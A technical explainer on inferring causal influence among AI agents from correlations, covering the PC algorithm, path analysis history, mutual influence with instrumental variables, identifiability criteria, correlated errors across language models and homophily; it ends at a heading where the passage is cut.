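Because a collider leaves a distinctive pattern, an algorithm can sometimes infer the directions of influence from correlations alone. The PC algorithm does this by testing which agents become uncorrelated when others stay fixed. Suppose the two researchers A and C both affect the writer B with strength 0.5, and B affects a briefing agent D with strength 0.6. The algorithm receives only the six correlations between these agents and proceeds as follows.

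1. It links every pair of agents, which gives six links without arrowheads.
2. It removes the link between any two agents that are uncorrelated. A and C lose their link here. The algorithm also stores which agents it was holding fixed when it removed a link, in this case none.
3. It tests the remaining pairs again while holding one other agent fixed, then two, and so on, choosing only from agents that still have a link to one of the pair. A and D correlate at 0.30, but their partial correlation given B is zero, so their link goes and the algorithm stores B. The same happens to C and D. Three links remain: A–B, C–B and B–D.
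4. It looks for two agents that both have a link to a third but not to each other. If the third agent is absent from the stored set for that pair, it must be a collider. B is absent from the set for A and C, so the algorithm draws A → B ← C. B is present in the set for A and D, so those two do not both point at B.
5. It directs any other link for which one direction would create a loop or a collider that step 4 ruled out. An arrow from D to B would make A and D both point at B, so the arrow must be B → D.

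In this example the algorithm recovers every arrow, but on the original chain of three it recovers none. It removes the link between A and C while holding B fixed, finds no collider and stops with the undirected links A–B–C. An undirected link means that the equivalence class contains diagrams with either direction, not that the two agents influence each other.

With a limited number of runs, no measured correlation is exactly zero, so the algorithm relies on statistical tests. With 100 runs and one agent held fixed, the usual 5% test treats any partial correlation between about −0.2 and 0.2 as zero. The algorithm will therefore often miss weak influences, and a link removed by mistake in step 3 can produce a false arrow in step 4.

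The algorithm also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects two of the agents. If one does, the algorithm may keep a link between them although neither influences the other. It further assumes faithfulness, meaning that two agents are uncorrelated, with or without others held fixed, only where the arrows of the diagram imply it. This assumption can fail when one agent influences another by two routes whose effects cancel, leaving the two uncorrelated.

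Suppose A affects B with strength 0.6 and B affects C with strength 0.5, as in the chain, but the briefing agent C also reads A's notes. Detailed notes distract C, so A's direct influence on it is −0.30. The indirect influence through B is +0.30, so the two cancel and A and C are uncorrelated. B and C correlate at 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32. The PC algorithm removes the link between A and C in step 2 and then returns A → B ← C. This diagram omits A's direct influence on C and reverses the arrow between B and C, yet it fits the correlations exactly, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.32.

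Waldorp and colleagues note that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of influence are arbitrary numbers. But near-cancellation is enough to make a test on a few hundred runs give the wrong result, and some systems cancel influences by design. For example, if a supervising agent gives more help whenever a draft is poor, the final quality may hardly vary with the draft's, even though the draft determines what the supervisor does.

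### Discovering causes or measuring assumed ones

Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University attacked Wright's method in the journal *Genetics* in 1922. Niles followed the statistician Karl Pearson, who held that causation was only perfect correlation and that perfect correlation never occurs in nature. On this view, a path coefficient had no separate causal influence to measure. Niles also argued that nobody could know in advance that a simple diagram was true, because every cause has causes of its own and a complete diagram would have to cover the whole universe.

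In his supposed counterexamples, Niles applied the method to several diagrams and obtained mathematically impossible coefficients, but Dong recounts that Niles had drawn the diagrams without arrowheads. Without arrowheads, A → B → C and A → B ← C look the same, although the first implies a correlation between A and C and the second implies none. Niles later blamed the draughtsman. Dong doubts this excuse because Niles's calculations show that he had not understood what the arrows were for.

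Wright replied in *The Theory of Path Coefficients* (1923) that he had never made the "preposterous claim" that his method could deduce causes from correlations. It combined correlations with causal knowledge that the investigator already had. Where that knowledge was uncertain, the investigator could use the method to work out the consequences of a hypothesis and compare them with the data. Niles answered that the mathematics seemed sound given its assumptions, but that he did not accept them. *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) includes this exchange and a remark by Burks, who used the method in 1928 and wrote that it "cannot, itself, uncover what is cause and what is effect".

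Wright was right about what his method claimed to do, but he said little about how anyone could know that a diagram was complete enough, only that isolating part of the universe works in practice. Dong gives the missing justification, which is that a diagram can leave out the earlier history of its variables as long as the factors entering from outside are independent of one another. For example, we don't need to know why A did well, provided that the reason didn't also affect B or C except through A.

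Denis and Legerski decline to name a winner of the debate, but they want researchers to stop associating path analysis with causation. This would prevent some careless conclusions, but the arrowheads would then mean nothing, since correlations have no direction. The PC algorithm reopens the dispute because it infers some directions from correlations. Niles's worry about assumptions still applies, though, because the algorithm replaces the assumption of a specific diagram with general assumptions about all diagrams, and correlations alone cannot establish those either.

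A good fit is weaker evidence than it may appear. The chain A → B → C has one testable implication, that ρ_AC equals ρ_AB × ρ_BC. If that product is 0.30, a correlation of 0.45 between A and C, measured over thousands of runs, would rule the chain out. A correlation of 0.30 would fit the chain, but it would fit equally well if the chain were reversed (C → B → A) or if B influenced both A and C. Adding a direct arrow from A to C makes the model fit any correlations.

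More runs also make the test more precise. With 50 runs, an estimated direct influence of zero is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.3, so the chain would pass the test even if A had a substantial direct influence on C. With 5,000 runs, the range narrows to about ±0.03.

People who run AI agents often know more about which arrows belong in a path diagram than Wright did in his work on guinea pigs, because exposure logs and time stamps can rule some out. But these records don't show that the residuals are independent. If three agents run on the same language model, a path model that omits this common cause will count some of their shared failures as influence.

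## When agents influence each other

The path models in the previous section exclude loops, but agents that exchange drafts, bids or arguments often affect each other. When two agents influence each other, infinitely many pairs of influence strengths could produce the same correlation between their outcomes, so an investigator needs an extra assumption or measurement. Economists and sociologists mostly use a private input for each agent, such as a hint that only that agent receives.

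### The simultaneous model

Take the research agent and the writing agent from the first section, and call them agent 1 and agent 2 to keep the letter B for the influence matrix. With each score measured from its mean, the model is

y_1 = b_12 y_2 + e_1

y_2 = b_21 y_1 + e_2

The coefficient b_12 is the writer's influence on the researcher, and b_21 is the researcher's influence on the writer. As before, e_1 and e_2 are the residuals. Because each score depends on the other, the equations have to be solved together:

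y_1 = (e_1 + b_12 e_2) / (1 − b_12 b_21)

y_2 = (b_21 e_1 + e_2) / (1 − b_12 b_21)

Suppose b_12 = 0.2 and b_21 = 0.5, and a lucky find raises e_1 by one point. The researcher's score rises by 1 and the writer's by 0.5. The better draft then adds 0.1 to the researcher's score, which adds 0.05 to the writer's, and so on until the researcher has gained 1.11 and the writer 0.56. If someone instead holds the researcher's score one point above its original value, the draft can no longer change it, and the writer's gain of 0.5 measures the influence b_21.

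The equations do not include time, so they apply only if the feedback settles before anyone records the outcomes. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to satisfy this condition. The recorded outcome can be the final state of the exchange, or it can be an average over a period much longer than the agents' reaction time, following a result the economist Franklin Fisher published in 1970. Both assume that the residuals stay constant during the exchange. The feedback must also die out, which for two agents means that the product b_12 b_21 lies between −1 and 1.

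With influences of 0.2 and 0.5, each round trip adds a tenth of what the previous one added, so the scores nearly settle after a few exchanges. With influences of 0.9 each way, more than a quarter of the eventual change is still to come after five round trips. Many systems of language-model agents stop after a fixed number of turns. If the scores are still changing at that point, it is better to record each turn separately and use the methods in "Using the order of events".

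The model also doesn't show how much an agent keeps of its own earlier position. Suppose the writer keeps half of its previous score at each turn and adds 0.25 times the researcher's. Once the scores settle, the data look as if the researcher's influence were 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. This is the right number for predicting the writer's final score, but the researcher's influence on any single turn is only half as large. The method fails if an agent keeps its entire previous score.

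### Three numbers and four unknowns

The outcomes give three numbers, the variances of the two scores and their covariance. Even if the residuals are independent, the model has four unknowns, namely the two influences and the two residual variances. If the residuals can be correlated, their covariance is a fifth unknown.

To find all the solutions, put both scores in standard-deviation units and let r be their correlation. The residuals are e_1 = y_1 − b_12 y_2 and e_2 = y_2 − b_21 y_1. If they are independent, their covariance is zero:

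r − b_12 − b_21 + r b_12 b_21 = 0

Solving for b_21 gives

b_21 = (r − b_12) / (1 − r b_12)

Any value of b_12 therefore has a matching b_21. These are four of the solutions for r = 0.6:

| Writer's influence on researcher (b_12) | Researcher's influence on writer (b_21) | Variance of e_1 | Variance of e_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
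| 0.6 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

Even the signs of the influences are uncertain. If b_12 = 0.9, then b_21 = −0.65, so the writer helps the researcher and the researcher harms the writer, even though their scores correlate at 0.6. Requiring the feedback to die out only limits b_12 to between −1 and 1. If the investigator knows that neither agent harms the other, both influences must lie between 0 and 0.6, and that range may be narrow enough for some decisions.

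Mutual influence can also produce no correlation. If r = 0, the formula gives b_21 = −b_12. For example, if one pricing bot followed its rival with an influence of 0.5 and the rival moved away from it with an influence of −0.5, their prices would be uncorrelated.

### Assuming equal influence or no loop

Assuming that the two influences are equal removes one unknown. With b_12 = b_21 = b, the condition above becomes

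r b² − 2b + r = 0

For r = 0.6 the solutions are 1/3 and 3, and the feedback dies out only for 1/3. The model is now identifiable, but the answer can be badly wrong. If the researcher influences the writer with strength 0.6 and the writer does not influence the researcher, the model under this assumption estimates that each influences the other with strength 1/3. The fit is still perfect, so checking it would not reveal the error.

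It is plausible that two agents influence each other equally if they are copies of one model with the same instructions and the same role. This is much less plausible if one agent is a researcher and the other a writer. Whether the influences are equal also depends on the units, because influences that are equal in standard deviations are unequal in points when one agent's scores vary more than the other's.

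A diagram without loops can give wrong estimates when agents influence each other. Suppose a researcher agent and a writer agent each influence the other with strength 1/3. An investigator who allows only an arrow from researcher to writer will regress the writer's score on the researcher's and get 0.6, nearly twice the true influence, and will miss the writer's influence on the researcher. Williams (2015) derives the size of the error in *Nonrecursive models (Extended Version)*. In standard-deviation units, the regression estimates b_21, the researcher's true influence on the writer, plus the covariance between the researcher's score, y_1, and the writer's error term, e_2. The two covary because e_2 affects the writer's score, which in turn affects the researcher's. In this example the covariance is 0.27, and 0.33 + 0.27 = 0.6.

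The error can go in either direction. Williams includes a hypothetical dataset of 500 cases in which one variable raises a second, and the second lowers the first. Ordinary regression estimates the first variable's effect on the second at 0.13, compared with 0.64 from two-stage least squares, which uses private inputs as described below.

### Why partial correlations do not help

In the previous section, a partial correlation of zero showed that one agent in a chain had no direct influence on another. Partial correlations cannot separate the two directions of a mutual influence. They come from the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ of the outcomes, which in the simultaneous model is

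Σ⁻¹ = (I − B)ᵀ Ω⁻¹ (I − B)

where Ω is the covariance matrix of the residuals. de Paula, Rasul and Souza (2020), in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, give this formula for a model of social influence and point out that finding the zeros of the matrix is not the same as finding out who influences whom. If the residuals are independent and agent i's has variance ω_i, the entry for two agents i and j is

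−b_ij/ω_i − b_ji/ω_j + Σ_k b_ki b_kj/ω_k

The first two terms add up the influences in both directions, so the entry is the same for (i, j) as for (j, i). The final sum runs over all other agents k and links agents that influence the same target. In the previous section's example, two independent research agents each influenced a writer with strength 0.5, and the writer's residual variance was 0.5. The entry for the two researchers is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to their partial correlation of −0.33, although neither influences the other.

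Longer loops have the same ambiguity. Lacerda and colleagues cite a proof by Thomas Richardson that reversing a loop leaves the same partial correlations at zero. If four agents each influence the next in a ring, the pattern of zeros shows which agents are neighbors but not the direction of influence.

### Private inputs

Suppose the researcher sometimes receives an extra source document, x_1, and the writer sometimes receives a better style guide, x_2. Neither agent sees the other's input. The equations become

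y_1 = b_12 y_2 + x_1 + e_1

y_2 = b_21 y_1 + x_2 + e_2

For simplicity, one unit of each input raises its own agent's score by one point before any feedback. With b_12 = 0.2 and b_21 = 0.5 as before, solving the equations gives the total response of each score to each input:

| Input that rises by 1 | Change in researcher's score | Change in writer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's document (x_1) | 1.11 | 0.56 |
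| Writer's style guide (x_2) | 0.22 | 1.11 |

Regressing each score on the two inputs gives estimates of these responses. The document can reach the writer only through the researcher, so the ratio of the responses in the first row is the researcher's influence on the writer, 0.56 / 1.11 = 0.5. Likewise, the second row gives the writer's influence on the researcher, 0.22 / 1.11 = 0.2. The feedback multiplies both numbers in a row by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio. The strength of the input also cancels, so we don't need to know how many points a document is worth.

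Econometricians call such an input an instrument. Each of the two variables needs an input that affects it but not the other (Allison 2018, *Instrumental Variables in Structural Equation Models*). The residuals may be correlated, so the method still works if the topic's easiness affects both agents. However, each input must be unrelated to both residuals. If an operator hands out extra documents mainly on hard topics, the scores will reflect the topic's difficulty as well as the effect of the documents.

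Two-stage least squares does the same calculation in a form that extends to more variables. To estimate the researcher's influence on the writer, one first regresses the researcher's score on both inputs to get a predicted score for each run, then regresses the writer's score on that prediction and the writer's own input. The predicted scores vary only because the inputs do, so they contain none of the noise that feeds back from the writer.

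If only the researcher has a private input, the investigator can still identify the researcher's influence on the writer, but can identify the writer's influence on the researcher only if their residuals are independent. If they are, the investigator can calculate the writer's residual from the researcher's estimated influence and use it as a private input for the writer. Hausman and Taylor (1983) work out when assumptions about coefficients and residual covariances together make an equation identifiable.

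### Leaks and weak inputs

An input leaks if it affects the other agent by a route that bypasses the first agent's recorded outcome. If the researcher's document also raises the writer's score directly by 0.2, the ratio in the first row becomes (0.5 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67, so the method overstates the researcher's influence by about a third. If neither agent influenced the other, the same leak would create an apparent influence of 0.2.

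An exposure log will show if a document was pasted into the writer's prompt, but other leaks are harder to see. The document might make the researcher's notes longer and easier to use without raising their score. The writer then benefits through the researcher, as intended, but not through the researcher's score. This kind of leak is likely whenever a single number is used to represent everything one agent passes to another.

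An input is weak if it barely changes its own agent's score. For example, with inputs and scores measured in standard deviations, the researcher might respond to the document by only 0.05 and the writer by 0.025. With 400 runs, each response has a standard error of about 0.05, so neither can be distinguished from zero, and the estimated influence, which is their ratio, could take almost any value. More runs solve this problem, but they don't remove a leak, and a leak causes more error when the input is weak. If the document's direct effect on the researcher is 0.05, then with a leak of 0.01, an influence of 0.5 is estimated as 0.67.

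Kenny (2012), in *Estimation with Instrumental Variables*, warns against looking for private inputs by regressing an agent's outcome on everything and picking an input whose coefficient is near zero. Feedback biases that regression, so a near-zero coefficient is weak evidence that the input has no direct effect on the agent. The claim that an input reaches only one agent has to come from knowledge of the system. People who build agent systems have an advantage because they can create inputs and control which agents receive them.

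Two or more private inputs per agent allow a partial check for leaks, since each input should give the same estimate of that agent's influence. If the estimates differ, at least one input leaks, though with only two it isn't clear which. Matching estimates are reassuring only if the inputs are unlikely to leak in the same way, as Kenny also notes. For example, two documents that both make the researcher's notes longer could give the same wrong estimate.

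### Friends' ambitions in Michigan

The sociologists Duncan, Haller and Portes applied this approach to teenage friends in 1968. They wanted to know how much each boy in a pair of best friends influences the other's career ambitions. According to SAS's *Introduction to Structural Equation Modeling with Latent Variables*, the data come from 442 seventeen-year-olds in Michigan. In 329 cases, a boy named another boy in the sample as his best friend. The career ambitions of the two boys in a pair correlate at 0.42.

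Stata's *Example 7 — Nonrecursive structural model* refits one of the models from the 1968 paper. Each boy's own intelligence serves as the private input: it may affect his own ambitions directly, but his friend's only through his own. The social status of both families may affect both boys. The total responses, with everything in standard deviations, are:

| Input that rises by 1 | Change in the boy's ambitions | Change in his friend's ambitions |
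|---|---|---|
| The boy's intelligence | 0.303 | 0.064 |
| His friend's intelligence | 0.109 | 0.392 |

The boy's influence on his friend is therefore 0.064 / 0.303 = 0.21, and the friend's influence on him is 0.109 / 0.392 = 0.28. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of −0.09 to 0.52 for the first and 0.03 to 0.53 for the second.

Private inputs make it possible to test whether two influences are equal. Stata's *Example 8 — Testing that coefficients are equal, and constraining them* compares the two influences and the three pairs of background effects, and finds no significant difference (p = 0.81). Constraining each pair to be equal gives an influence of 0.25 in each direction, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. The data are also compatible with quite unequal influences, so the test is only weak support for equality. A better reason to expect equality is that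 "boy" and "friend" are nearly arbitrary labels here, unlike "researcher" and "writer".

The interval is probably too narrow. SAS's guide notes that some boys appear in more than one pair, so the data may contain only about half as much information as 329 independent pairs would. With half the sample size, the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.53, which includes zero, or no influence. Restricting the data to boys whose best friend was also in the sample may also bias the result.

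A more basic doubt is whether the private inputs are really private. A clever friend might raise a boy's ambitions by helping him with schoolwork, whatever career the friend has in mind. If one boy's intelligence had a direct effect of just 0.064 on his friend's ambitions, it would account for all of his estimated influence. The model cannot test for this effect because it has as many unknowns as correlations to explain, so it fits perfectly whether or not the effect exists.

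Kenny says the study uses family background as the private input, which requires that one boy's parents have no direct effect on the other boy. Stata's version allows that effect. When the effect is constrained to be equal in both directions, the estimate is 0.09 and its interval just excludes zero, so one boy's family background may well have a small direct effect on the other boy.

Friends also choose each other, and *An Aspiring Friend Is a Friend Indeed*, a paper on school peers in Brazil, identifies this selection and simultaneous influence as the two main obstacles to measuring how friends affect each other. The Michigan model allows friends' residuals to correlate, so it can account for friends who are alike in unrecorded ways. But if clever boys pick friends who are more ambitious than those friends' intelligence and background would predict, a boy's intelligence becomes correlated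 with his friend's residual. An operator who assigns the best-equipped research agents to the best writers creates the same problem, and assigning partners at random avoids it.

Ordinary regressions on the same correlations would have given similar estimates of influence, about 0.24 and 0.27. That agreement is partly luck, because feedback pushes the regression estimates up while a negative correlation between the residuals pushes them down. The model estimates that correlation at −0.23, with an interval from −0.66 to 0.19, so nobody could have known in advance that the two errors would nearly cancel.

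### Conditions for identifiability

With more agents or inputs, it is harder to see which influences the data determine. Econometricians use two conditions to check this when any two residuals may correlate. Lecture slides from UC Santa Cruz describe one of them, the order condition, as a counting rule. The equation for each agent's outcome must leave out at least as many variables as there are other agents. With two agents, each equation must leave out at least one variable, such as the other agent's private input. The order condition is necessary but not sufficient for the data to determine the influences.

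The rank condition is sufficient, and it requires that the variables left out of an agent's equation move the other agents in different enough ways. Suppose three agents all influence each other, and agent 2 has two private inputs while agent 3 has none. The equation for agent 1 leaves out two variables, as the order condition requires. But both inputs enter through agent 2, so nothing moves agent 3 separately, and the data cannot distinguish agent 3's influence on agent 1 from agent 2's.

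These conditions can be too strict if some residuals are known to be independent. *Half-trek criterion for generic identifiability of linear structural equation models* (Foygel, Draisma and Drton, 2012) gives a test that uses this knowledge and also allows loops. The test works on a path diagram in which a double-headed arrow connects any two variables whose residuals may correlate.

Their paper uses a simple count to rule out many diagrams. A model cannot be identifiable if it has more arrows, single and double-headed, than pairs of variables. Two agents form one pair, and mutual influence needs two arrows, so the model fails. Adding a private input for each agent makes four variables and six pairs. The diagram then has six arrows: one from each input to its agent, two between the agents, a double-headed arrow between the agents' residuals, and another between the inputs. Six is within the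 limit, but a leak from one agent's input to the other agent would add a seventh arrow, and the model would fail again.

Passing the count isn't enough, so the half-trek criterion looks at the routes. A half-trek is a route that follows arrows forward all the way, or crosses one double-headed arrow first and then follows arrows forward. To solve for the direct influences on an agent, one needs a set of helper variables that meets four requirements:

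1. There are as many helpers as the agent has direct causes.
2. No helper is the agent itself or shares a double-headed arrow with it.
3. Separate half-treks lead from the helpers to the direct causes, one to each. They must start at different variables and must not overlap in their forward parts.
4. If a half-trek leads from the agent to a helper, the helper's own equation must already have been solved.

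The researcher has two direct causes, its document and the writer. The two private inputs can serve as helpers. The document is one of the direct causes, so its route has length zero. The style guide reaches the writer by a single arrow. The same argument applies to the writer, so the data determine both influences. A computer can check the criterion quickly even for large diagrams, because the running time grows only as a power of the number of variables.

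The guarantee holds for almost all strengths of influence, with exceptions such as an input that has no effect. Foygel and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way model in which cigarette taxes affect how much pregnant women smoke, and smoking affects birth weight. If taxes don't change smoking, researchers can't use the data to separate the effect of smoking from that of unrecorded factors.

Some diagrams satisfy neither this criterion nor a companion test for models with infinitely many solutions. *Algebraic Equivalence of Linear Structural Equation Models* (2018) notes that some of these diagrams are identifiable and others aren't. Foygel and colleagues mention an intermediate case, in which three or more agents form a ring with known directions and independent residuals. The correlations in such a ring usually leave exactly two possible sets of influences, compared with infinitely many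 for two agents. *Half-Trek Criterion for Identifiability of Latent Variable Models* (2022) extends the approach to diagrams that show hidden shared causes as separate nodes, including causes that affect every recorded variable.

### Using noise that is not normally distributed

If neither agent has a private input, the distribution of the residuals may help. When the residuals are independent and spread evenly over a fixed range, a plot of the researcher's score against the writer's for thousands of runs fills a parallelogram. A change in e_1 alone moves a point b_21 units up for each unit across, and a change in e_2 alone moves it b_12 units across for each unit up, so the slopes of the sides reveal the two influences. When the residuals are normally distributed, the points form an oval cloud with no sides to measure.

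The parallelogram doesn't show which pair of sides belongs to which agent's residual. With influences b_12 = 0.2 and b_21 = 0.5, swapping the residuals gives a second solution, b_12 = 1/0.5 = 2 and b_21 = 1/0.2 = 5. The product of the influences is 0.1 in the first solution and 10 in the second. Feedback would grow without limit in the second solution, so that solution cannot describe an exchange that settled. If influence runs only one way, the swapped solution doesn't exist, and the method returns the one-way influence.

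Lacerda and colleagues generalize this to any number of agents. Their method uses independent component analysis to find combinations of the outcomes that are statistically independent of one another. These combinations are the residuals in an unknown order, and each order that yields a valid model is a candidate. Exactly one candidate is stable if no two loops share an agent. Otherwise, several may be stable, and the data do not determine which is correct.

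The method was tested on 15,000 simulated observations of five variables, three of which formed a loop. It returned two candidate models, the correct one and one with the loop reversed. Only the correct model was stable.

*Causal Discovery for Linear Non-Gaussian Models with Disjoint Cycles* (Drton, Garrote-López and colleagues, 2025) showed exactly when two diagrams with loops generate the same set of non-normal distributions. It also introduced an efficient algorithm for diagrams whose loops share no agents, which finds the correct structure as the number of observations grows. The algorithm starts with simple equations among averages of products of the outcomes, which hold only for loops that no agent outside the loop influences.

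These conditions are hard for groups of AI agents to meet. At most one residual may be normally distributed, but scores that average many small subtasks tend to be close to normal. The relations must be linear, which describes pass-or-fail scores poorly. The residuals must also be independent, so an unrecorded factor such as task difficulty can make agents appear to influence each other when they don't. Using private inputs doesn't require independent residuals, so it is the safer choice wherever the operator can provide them.

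## When a shared cause makes agents move together

Private inputs, described in the previous section, can distinguish influence from a shared cause, but many logs don't contain any. The other methods all require some information or assumption about the shared cause, and each can fail.

### What AI agents have in common

AI agents often share more than people in a group do. They may run on the same base model, or on different models trained on much of the same text. Their operator may give them all the same prompt. They face the same tasks, some easier than others, and the same environment, so a market crash or a broken search tool affects all of them at once. Agents that train at the same time also tend to improve together (see "Influence among agents that are still learning").

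A correlation across runs requires something that varies between runs, such as task difficulty. A base model that stays the same in every run cannot by itself make two agents' scores rise and fall together, but it makes the agents react alike to whatever does vary. Two copies of a model that is bad at geometry will both fail on the geometry tasks. If the operator replaces the model or changes a shared prompt halfway through the data collection, that change becomes a varying cause itself, and all the agents' scores may shift on the same day.

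Even repeated answers from a single model correlate, because some questions are harder for it than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of this kind between 0.53 and 0.97. If every pair of N answers has correlation ρ, the effective sample size is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Ten answers are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers when ρ is 0.53, and about 1.03 when ρ is 0.97.

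Shared information has a similar effect. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three different models judged how prediction-market questions had turned out, and their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. They typically failed together because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that compete for a limited resource. Their choices are uncorrelated if each decides at random, but if they reason in similar ways about the same record of demand, they tend to choose the same thing and overload the resource, even though none of them has influenced another.

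### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors. Counting shared correct answers too would have made any two accurate models look related.

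The researchers then used a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Using models from different companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors are independent, especially if all the models are accurate.

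Part of this agreement arises because some questions have wrong answers that tempt almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using all the other models to estimate how much agreement each question would produce anyway. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that one persuasive agent had misled the rest.

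Copies of one model can often fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model interpret a teammate's behaviour. For the Claude models it tested, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Much of this excess was not specific to the model. The model-specific part was a factor of 1.66 for Claude Opus 5.5, while Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini showed no model-specific excess.

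Adjusting for difficulty doesn't always remove the correlation. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one cluster of models correlated at 0.90 across 62 tasks, and still at 0.84 after adjusting for the average on each question. Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12, so not every pair of models is highly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as those of different Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by a separate set of open-weight judges, hardly changed the average correlation on at least one dataset, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

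One explanation is that a single difficulty rating leaves out most of what models react to. Two questions can be equally hard, one because of a misleading word and the other because of a long calculation, and similar models will tend to get the same one wrong. In the Fermi questions of the first section, subtracting the teammates' shared error on each question did remove nearly all of the correlation. Unlike a difficulty rating, that error includes whether the answers were too high or too low.

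The grader can be another shared cause. Kim and his co-authors also tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. If one language model scores a whole team, its mistakes can make the agents' scores correlate even when the quality of their work doesn't.

### Three agents that never interact

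Suppose three agents work separately on the same tasks and, in standard-deviation units, each agent's score is 0.6 times the task's easiness plus independent noise. Any two agents' scores then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

An investigator who didn't record easiness might fit a path model in which agents 1 and 2 are correlated and both affect agent 3. By symmetry the two path coefficients are equal, and the tracing rules give

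0.36 = p + 0.36 p, so p = 0.36 / 1.36 ≈ 0.26

In the model, each of the two agents has an influence of 0.26 on the third. Neither influence is real, but the model fits the correlations perfectly.

Now suppose the investigator has a rating of the tasks' easiness that correlates at 0.8 with the true value. The rating correlates at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 with each score, so the partial correlation of two agents given the rating is

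(0.36 − 0.48²) / (1 − 0.48²) ≈ 0.17

A model with one agent as the cause of another would also estimate this same influence after adjusting for the rating. With two agents as causes, the estimate is 0.14 for each.

| Correlation of the rating with true easiness | Partial correlation of two agents | False influence of each of two agents on the third |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
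| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the rating of the shared cause is imperfect, more runs make a false influence look more certain, because the error bar shrinks but the leftover correlation remains. A partial correlation of 0.17 passes the usual 5% test with 200 runs, and one of 0.05 passes with 5,000.

Ignoring a hidden cause can also lead agents to choose badly. In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma where hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both what each prisoner is inclined to do and how much the prisoner loses by doing it. Prisoners who follow their inclinations lose nothing in one version, where the inclinations suit the circumstances, but lose an average of 2.4 each per round in another, where the inclinations are exactly wrong. If an experimenter dictates the choices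 without regard to the circumstances, the two versions give identical results. Records of what prisoners chose by themselves would therefore suggest that the same choice has different effects in the two versions.

If both players ignore the hidden circumstances, they always betray each other and lose 1.9 per round. If they use their own inclinations as clues to the circumstances, both can lose nothing. In a test of 10,000 rounds, an agent that had learned this stayed near zero, while an opponent that copied its previous move lost about 35,000. The benefit depends on having such a clue, and a log of outcomes usually doesn't contain one.

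### When agents choose similar partners

In the cases so far, agents shared a cause because somebody gave them the same task or model. On platforms where agents choose whom to follow, they can also share traits because similar agents seek each other out, a tendency sociologists call homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observations cannot separate homophily from influence if the traits behind the choice are hidden.

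Suppose agent i has a hidden trait X_i, such as a cautious personality set by its system prompt. The trait affects the agent's outcome Y_i at every time t. It also affects whom the agent follows, and A_ij = 1 means that i follows j. Even if no agent influences another, there is a route from j's earlier outcome to i's later one:

Y_j(t − 1) ← X_j → A_ij ← X_i → Y_i(t)

The link A_ij is a collider because both agents' hidden traits affect it. Looking only at connected pairs conditions on the link, which makes the two traits correlate and opens the path that runs through them.

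Suppose half of the agents are cautious and half are bold, and 80% of links connect agents of the same type. The traits of linked agents then correlate at 0.6. If each outcome loads on the trait at 0.6, the followed agent's outcome predicts the follower's next outcome with a coefficient of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22. Adjusting for the follower's own previous outcome only lowers this to 0.145, because one outcome is a noisy measure of the trait. The followed agent's outcome also comes before the follower's, as it would if there were real influence, so nothing in the records looks suspicious.

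Shalizi and Thomas show that the confounding remains even after adjusting for both agents' other outcomes, adding a third agent, or assuming that all relations are linear. The influence becomes identifiable if the recorded traits capture either everything that links the hidden trait to outcomes or everything that links it to the choice of partner. The second option may be practical for AI agents. If a program decides which agents see whose posts, and the operator logs all the information the program uses, the investigator can adjust for that information without knowing the agents' hidden traits.

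Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In a second simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person one of two fixed traits and an initial choice decided by a coin toss. People with the same trait were more likely to be connected, and at each step one person almost always copied the choice of a random neighbour. The trait had no effect on the choice, but the two became correlated as choices spread through each cluster. In one run the correlation changed sign. In the same way, a habit that agents on the same base model picked up from one another could look like a property of the model.

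### Asymmetric ties without influence

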